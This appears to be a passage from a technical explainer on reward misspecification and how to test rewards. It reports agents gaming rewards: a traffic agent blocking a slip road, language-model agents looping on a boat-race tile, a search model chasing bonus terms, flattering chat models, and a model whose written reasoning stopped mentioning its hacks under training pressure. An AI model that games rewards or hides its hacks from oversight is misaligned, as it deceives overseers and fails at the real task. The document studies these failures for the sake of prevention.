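Unless the written weights w̃ are a positive multiple of the true weights w, some change d in the expected feature counts raises the written return and lowers the true one (w̃ · d > 0 and w · d < 0). Suppose the true injury penalty is 5,000,000 and the written one is 1,000. Saving 50 steps per trip, worth 5 under both sets of weights, while causing one more injury per 1,000 trips then raises the written return by 5 − 1 = 4 and lowers the true one by 5,000 − 5 = 4,995. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) treats such disagreements between two rewards formally. In practice, they do harm only if some policy in the environment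 can bring about the change.

Optimisation is a search, and a longer search is more likely to reach policies that the reward ranks wrongly. Suppose a designer tries a number of policies and keeps the one with the highest score. Most have true values spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds a random error with the same standard deviation. One policy in 500 exploits a loophole and scores 10, although its true value is −10.

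| Policies tried | Chance of trying a loophole | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 18% | 4.7 | −0.4 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 9.3 | −8.3 |

The score keeps rising while the true value collapses. Without loopholes, the highest-scoring of 1,000 policies would have a true value of about 2.3, so ordinary random errors make the search less effective but not harmful. The harm comes from rare policies with very large errors, which a short test may never reach.

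### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, looked for this pattern in trained agents. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents of different sizes on each reward, and scored the agents with a separate true reward. Some faulty rewards used the right variables with the wrong weights. Others used a different variable for the same idea, left out an outcome, or measured only part of the area that mattered.

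| Task and true aims | Fault in the training reward | True reward fell in larger agents? | Sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic: short commutes, gentle driving | Acceleration penalty too small | no | no |
| | Lane-change penalty too small | yes | yes |
| | Average speed instead of commute time | yes | yes |
| | Speed measured only near the slip road | yes | yes |
| Pandemic: health, economy, politics | Health weight too small | no | no |
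| | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game: points, smooth flying | Movement weight too small | no | no |
| | Penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin: cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost | yes | no |

Only one of the four rewards with wrong weights lowered the true reward, compared with four of the other five. This suggests checking the features before fine-tuning the weights. However, Pan and colleagues chose how wrong each weight was, and larger errors might have done more damage.

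The traffic agent that stopped cars on a slip road did so only when its neural network was large enough. Agents with smaller networks let the cars merge, which slowed the main road slightly. Stopping the cars earned more reward because it raised the average speed. For example, with 20 cars on the main road and one on the slip road, all 21 might travel at 20 metres per second if the car merges. If it stops and never reaches its destination, but the others travel at 25, the average rises to 20 × 25/21 = 23.8 metres per second.

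In the pandemic task, larger agents imposed restrictions earlier. This kept both the number of patients in intensive care and the average level of restrictions low, which is arguably good policy. But the true reward also subtracted a political penalty for strict rules when the public saw few signs of infection. Whether the insulin result counts as a failure also depends on the chosen aim. Larger agents reduced the patient's health risk more but used more insulin. At Pan and colleagues' prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin saves money only if preventing one visit takes fewer than about 4,200 units. A patient who can afford the insulin would probably prefer the "faulty" reward.

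A reward that works under one kind of improvement in capability, such as a larger network, may fail under another. In Riverraid, larger networks did no harm when the movement weight was too small, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic task, and more testing for infections lowered it slightly in the pandemic task.

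Pan and colleagues also checked whether a simple correlation would have exposed the faulty rewards. They recorded 30 trajectories from each of several agents and measured how the faulty reward correlated with the true one. The correlation was strongly positive in most cases, even where training later lowered the true reward, and was negative only for the reward based on average speed. It was also lower for trained agents than for beginners. A high correlation among a beginner's trajectories is weak evidence that the two rewards will agree on the unusual trajectories that training later produces.

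#### Loopholes that agents find at once

A loophole can also be so close to the starting point that the agent never gets past it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models text versions of nine small grid worlds built in 2017 to test the safety of reinforcement learning agents. One is a boat race on a circular track, where the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction. A hidden score, not used in training, measures progress around the track.

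After training on the visible reward, models with 7 and 14 billion parameters kept stepping on and off one arrow tile. Their visible reward was about 22 and their hidden score was near 0. Another model, without this training, went around the track properly and got a visible reward of 24 and a hidden score of 48. The visible reward differs little between the two behaviours, and the trained models settled on the one they found first. A designer who checks only that the good policy scores at least as well as the bad one would miss this problem. The good policy needs to score clearly higher, and the agent needs a reasonable chance of trying it.

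Çağatan and Zhao tested several remedies on other grids. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the hack without preventing it. Neither giving the model a longer record of its own moves nor assigning credit to individual steps made any difference. A mild bonus for random choices had little effect, while a stronger one made the output incoherent. These remedies don't change which behaviour is rewarded, so it is not surprising that the models still learned the hack.

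A third grid reproduced the incentive to end an episode early. The agent loses 1 per step, and walking into water ends the episode. Smaller models learned to head for the water because drowning early gave a higher return than wandering without finding the goal. One of the 14-billion-parameter runs learned to reach the goal, but not all of them did.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Knox and colleagues learned that driving teams tuned their rewards by trial and error, but knew of no research on the consequences. Booth and colleagues studied those consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computational experiments showed that a reward can be overfitted to a learning algorithm and its settings, and so work poorly with others. They then observed expert practitioners designing rewards and found the same problem.

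The experts worked on Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The agent's goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The designer sets a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst.

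Booth and colleagues found that experts typically judged each of these states separately, although an agent maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. Suppose an expert gives 1 for being fed, 0.7 for being hungry but not thirsty, and 0 for being thirsty. If an agent that makes 30-step round trips between food and water spends 10 steps per trip in each state, it averages (10 + 7 + 0)/30 = 0.57 per step. An agent that stays by the water and keeps drinking is thirsty about a tenth of the time and averages 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The best policy therefore never eats, even though the expert's ranking of the states looks sensible.

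Overfitting is harder to spot because the trained agent behaves well. Designers who tune a reward by trial and error select one that compensates for the weaknesses of the algorithm they are using. For example, a large bonus for visiting the water might help an agent that explores too little but hinder one that explores enough. The designer notices the problem only when the team changes the algorithm, the learning rate or the episode length.

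The designer can guard against this by training several kinds of agent on the same reward. Muslimani and colleagues did 540 training runs for each reward they compared, combining three algorithms, six learning rates, three levels of exploration and ten random seeds. That many runs is practical on a 4 by 4 grid, but for a large robot simulation, most designers don't try even a second algorithm with a few seeds.

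### Bonuses for looking like a good search agent

Language models bring the same faults into a setting where the behaviour is text. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a language model to answer questions with the help of a search tool. The reward had five terms:

- a score from 0 to 1 for the correctness of the answer
- a bonus for using words from the retrieved passages
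- a penalty for the number of tool calls
- a penalty for repeated searches
- a penalty for badly formed tool calls

At step 500, the model answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%, even though the model used the retrieved text 88% of the time and made about one search per question. Around step 1,300, its answers became too long and training collapsed. Doubling the permitted length did not prevent another collapse.

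Verma blames the form of the reward, because each behaviour term adds reward whether or not the answer is correct. On this view, changing the weights only changes how the model can exploit the reward. A rough calculation supports most of that diagnosis. It treats every answer as either right or wrong, and assumes that the four behaviour terms together rose by 0.3 while accuracy fell by 6.9 percentage points. With a weight of 1 on correctness, the fall in accuracy lowers the average reward by 0.069, so the total still rises by 0.23. With a weight of 5, it lowers the reward by 0.345, so the total falls. But the total would still rise if the model gave up only 5 points of accuracy for the same 0.3, so a larger weight limits the problem without ruling it out.

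Verma's remedy was to let the other terms count only to the extent that the answer is correct. Let C be the correctness score and B the sum of the other four terms. The reward becomes

C + C × σ(C) × B, where σ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−C))

The factor in front of B is 0 for a wrong answer and 0.73 for a fully correct one. Under the same assumptions as before, with B starting at 0, the average reward is 0.268 at the higher accuracy and 0.199 × (1 + 0.73 × 0.3) = 0.243 at the lower one. Giving up accuracy to raise B now lowers the model's average reward. It would increase the reward only if B rose by more than about 0.47, which is much harder but still possible.

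Verma reports that the hacking stopped. Dropping the behaviour terms altogether was worse, because the model made far too many tool calls and collapsed by about step 600. But if nearly every answer is wrong, the gate stays closed and the model learns nothing from the behaviour terms.

The gate also covers the penalties, so a model that is going to be wrong anyway can make any number of searches without losing reward. This drawback matters more outside question answering. If the delivery robot's designer multiplied the injury penalty by "parcel delivered", injuries on failed trips would have no penalty. A designer should therefore gate bonuses for good conduct but not penalties for harm.

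### Training on what an agent writes

Some rewards depend on an account of the agent's behaviour that the agent itself produces. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text it produces before its answer. Three measures changed over the course of the run:

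| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with hacking | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | 11.2% to 36.4% |

Counting only the wording would have shown a 61% improvement, although the solutions were getting worse. If the second row is a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46.

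In a comparable run, Google hid the reasoning from the training process, and the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the model stopped mentioning its hacks in the other run because of training pressure on its reasoning. The comparable run was small and wasn't used for any released model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

The delivery robot would have this problem if it filled in its own incident log and lost reward for each entry. It would earn the same reward by leaving the log blank as by hitting nobody, and leaving the log blank is much easier to learn. A designer who needs an accurate log should keep it out of the reward and detect injuries by other means.

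### Errors in learned rewards

Learning the reward from people avoids some of these mistakes but introduces others. For example, it can reward a feature that merely accompanied what people liked. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien and colleagues (2023) found that learned rewards could predict human-like preferences on held-out pairs almost perfectly, yet the policies trained on them performed poorly. Irrelevant features, noisy preferences and information missing from the agent's observations made this worse. Optimisation drove the policies into situations unlike the training data, where the learned reward was high and the true reward was low.

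*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a simple model of the effect for language models. The learned reward for an answer is

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the chance that people would find the answer acceptable, s is a cue with no value of its own, and α is the share of the reward that tracks q. Developers usually train the model to raise r while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. With a penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/λ) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

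Suppose a model gives two kinds of answer equally often. Plain, accurate answers have q = 0.9 and s = 0, and polished, inaccurate ones have q = 0.3 and s = 1. If α is 0.5, the accurate answers get a reward of 0.45 and the inaccurate ones get 0.65.

| Penalty strength λ | Share of polished, inaccurate answers | Acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 37% |
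| 0.05 | 98% | 31% |

A weak penalty on change does more harm here because it allows more optimisation. If α were above 0.625, the accurate answers would have the higher reward and the same optimisation would help. The designer may not notice whether α is above or below 0.625, because either reward would predict people's choices well if polish and accuracy went together in most of the answers they compared.

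#### When the reward model becomes the target

Pan and colleagues list several early cases of agents over-optimising a learned reward. In three Atari games, an agent trained against a reward predictor that no longer received new data reached high predicted scores but low real scores. An agent playing Pong learned to hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. A language model trained too hard on a learned reward for summaries wrote summaries that people rated worse.

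Large developers still run into this problem. Çağatan and Zhao mention the flattery of OpenAI's chat models in 2025. That April, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it agreed with users too readily. The company later attributed this partly to an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward that limited flattery. Both kinds of reward design contributed, because people's ratings favoured flattery and the new reward reduced the effective weight of the existing one. Çağatan and Zhao add that methods which train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, over-optimise in a similar way.

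Learned rewards also give low scores to faults that hand-written ones miss. In the BIRD experiments, the preference-based reward scored the dangerous itch-scratching policy poorly, though the hand-written one had scored it well, because people's judgements can cover outcomes that a designer forgot to list or weighted badly. But anyone can read a hand-written formula and see that its collision penalty is too small, while an error in a neural network may go unnoticed until an agent exploits it.

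The usual way to repair a learned reward is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's trajectories and refit it. If the Pong agent has started rallying endlessly, people can mark those rallies as worse than winning a point. Freezing the reward, as in the Atari example, prevents this correction. New comparisons help only if people can recognise the fault, and they would struggle to spot excessive force that does not show on video.

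### Ranking known trajectories

A designer can find some errors before training anything. The eight checks by Knox and colleagues examine the written formula, and a further test is to compare its ranking of trajectories with a person's. Muslimani and colleagues turn this into a number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone ranks a set of trajectories, or gambles between them, and the designer ranks the same set by expected return. The coefficient is

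(P − Q)/√((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. Full agreement gives 1 and a reversed ranking gives −1.

In their example, a safe drive returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 10% chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The gamble therefore has a higher expected return than staying parked, though most people would prefer to stay parked. The reward and human preferences agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

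The designer could raise the coefficient to 1 by lowering the crash return to −91, which puts the gamble just below zero. But by the formula for accepted risk, the car would still set off with a crash risk of up to 10/101, or almost 10%. The coefficient reflects only the comparisons in the set, so a designer who wants at most one crash in a million trips has to include a gamble close to that risk. Every pair also counts equally, so a wrong order on injuries lowers the coefficient no more than one on a few extra steps. The list of disagreements is therefore more useful than the coefficient alone.

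Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding potential-based shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged. The proof for shaping assumes that the compared trajectories have the same distribution of starting states and never end. In episodic tasks, the designer also has to set the potential to 0 at the end of each episode.

A small set of trajectories can be enough if it is varied. In Hungry-Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories closely matched those from 1,200. The researchers generated the trajectories with partly trained agents that had learned from different rewards and so behaved in clearly different ways.

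#### The user study

In a study on Hungry-Thirsty, eleven people with reinforcement learning experience saw pairs of reward functions and had to choose the one that better matched a domain expert's ranking of 12 trajectories. Sometimes they saw only the two functions, sometimes also the coefficients, and sometimes a diagram of the two rankings as well.

| Information given | Chose the reward that trained better agents | Mental workload, 1 to 7 |
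|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| With coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| With coefficient and diagram | 95% | 1.83 |

Given only the reward functions, the expert's ranking and videos of the trajectories, 55% of the participants did no better than chance, though three chose correctly every time without help. Reading a reward function is evidently a poor way to predict what an agent will learn from it. The coefficient also roughly halved the average time taken, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the time excludes making the ranking.

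Muslimani and colleagues produced the study's "expert" ranking with a formula that ordered trajectories by the number of steps without hunger, the same measure later used to judge the trained agents. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps when the ranking is right, but a real expert's ranking may contain mistakes. The participants also chose between finished rewards rather than writing their own. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the work from tuning rewards to learning them.

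### Searching for loopholes

A ranking covers only behaviour that somebody thought to include, so the next test is to train agents and check for behaviour it missed. The results of Pan and colleagues suggest training at least one agent for longer, and with a larger network, than the designer plans for the final one. If its reward rises while deliveries fall or injuries increase, the reward has a loophole that the final agent might find later. Odd trajectories with high reward are worth inspecting even when the averages are fine. In Riverraid, where agents were rewarded for staying alive without shooting, some did so by exploiting a bug that stopped their plane at the start of the level.

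The choice of test environments also affects the quality of the reward. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) compared random test roads, difficult ones, and roads that its method selected as informative about the reward. In simulations with an artificial designer, the selected roads led to better rewards than either alternative. Some of the selected roads looked easy, but the self-driving car crashed on one that was nearly empty, with two other cars. A designer who tested only heavy traffic would have missed this failure.

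The designer can also compare a new policy with an older one that people trust. Pan and colleagues built detectors that measure how differently the two policies would act in the same situations. They rated each detector by how often it gave a harmful policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, so guessing would get 50%. One detector reached 88.9% for a traffic bottleneck but 45.2% for the pandemic task. Another reached 88.1% for the pandemic task but 57.1% for one of the traffic faults. Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, so a warning is a reason to examine a policy more closely, but the lack of one is weak evidence that the policy is acceptable.

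### Keeping one measure out of training

Verma found the search agent's falling accuracy by testing it on questions outside the training data, and Çağatan and Zhao found the boat-race loop by keeping a hidden score. A designer needs at least one such measure that is as close as possible to what people want and contributes nothing to the reward. For the delivery robot, a person could count injuries and broken parcels in a random sample of recorded trips, without looking at the robot's sensor readings.

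The sample has to be large enough to show the change. With 36 questions, an accuracy of 26.8% has a standard error of about 7.4 percentage points, more than the whole decline in Verma's run. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2 points. Verma mentions a test whose ranking of models changed when it grew from 36 samples to 500. Rare injuries require far larger samples. A robot must complete about 300,000 trips without an injury before its designer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000.

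A designer who uses this measure to choose among many rewards needs a second measure, with fresh trips, for the final decision, because the winner may have scored well through a fault in the first. If the policy fails the final test, the designer has learned something about the reward from those trips, so the next version needs to be tested on new ones.
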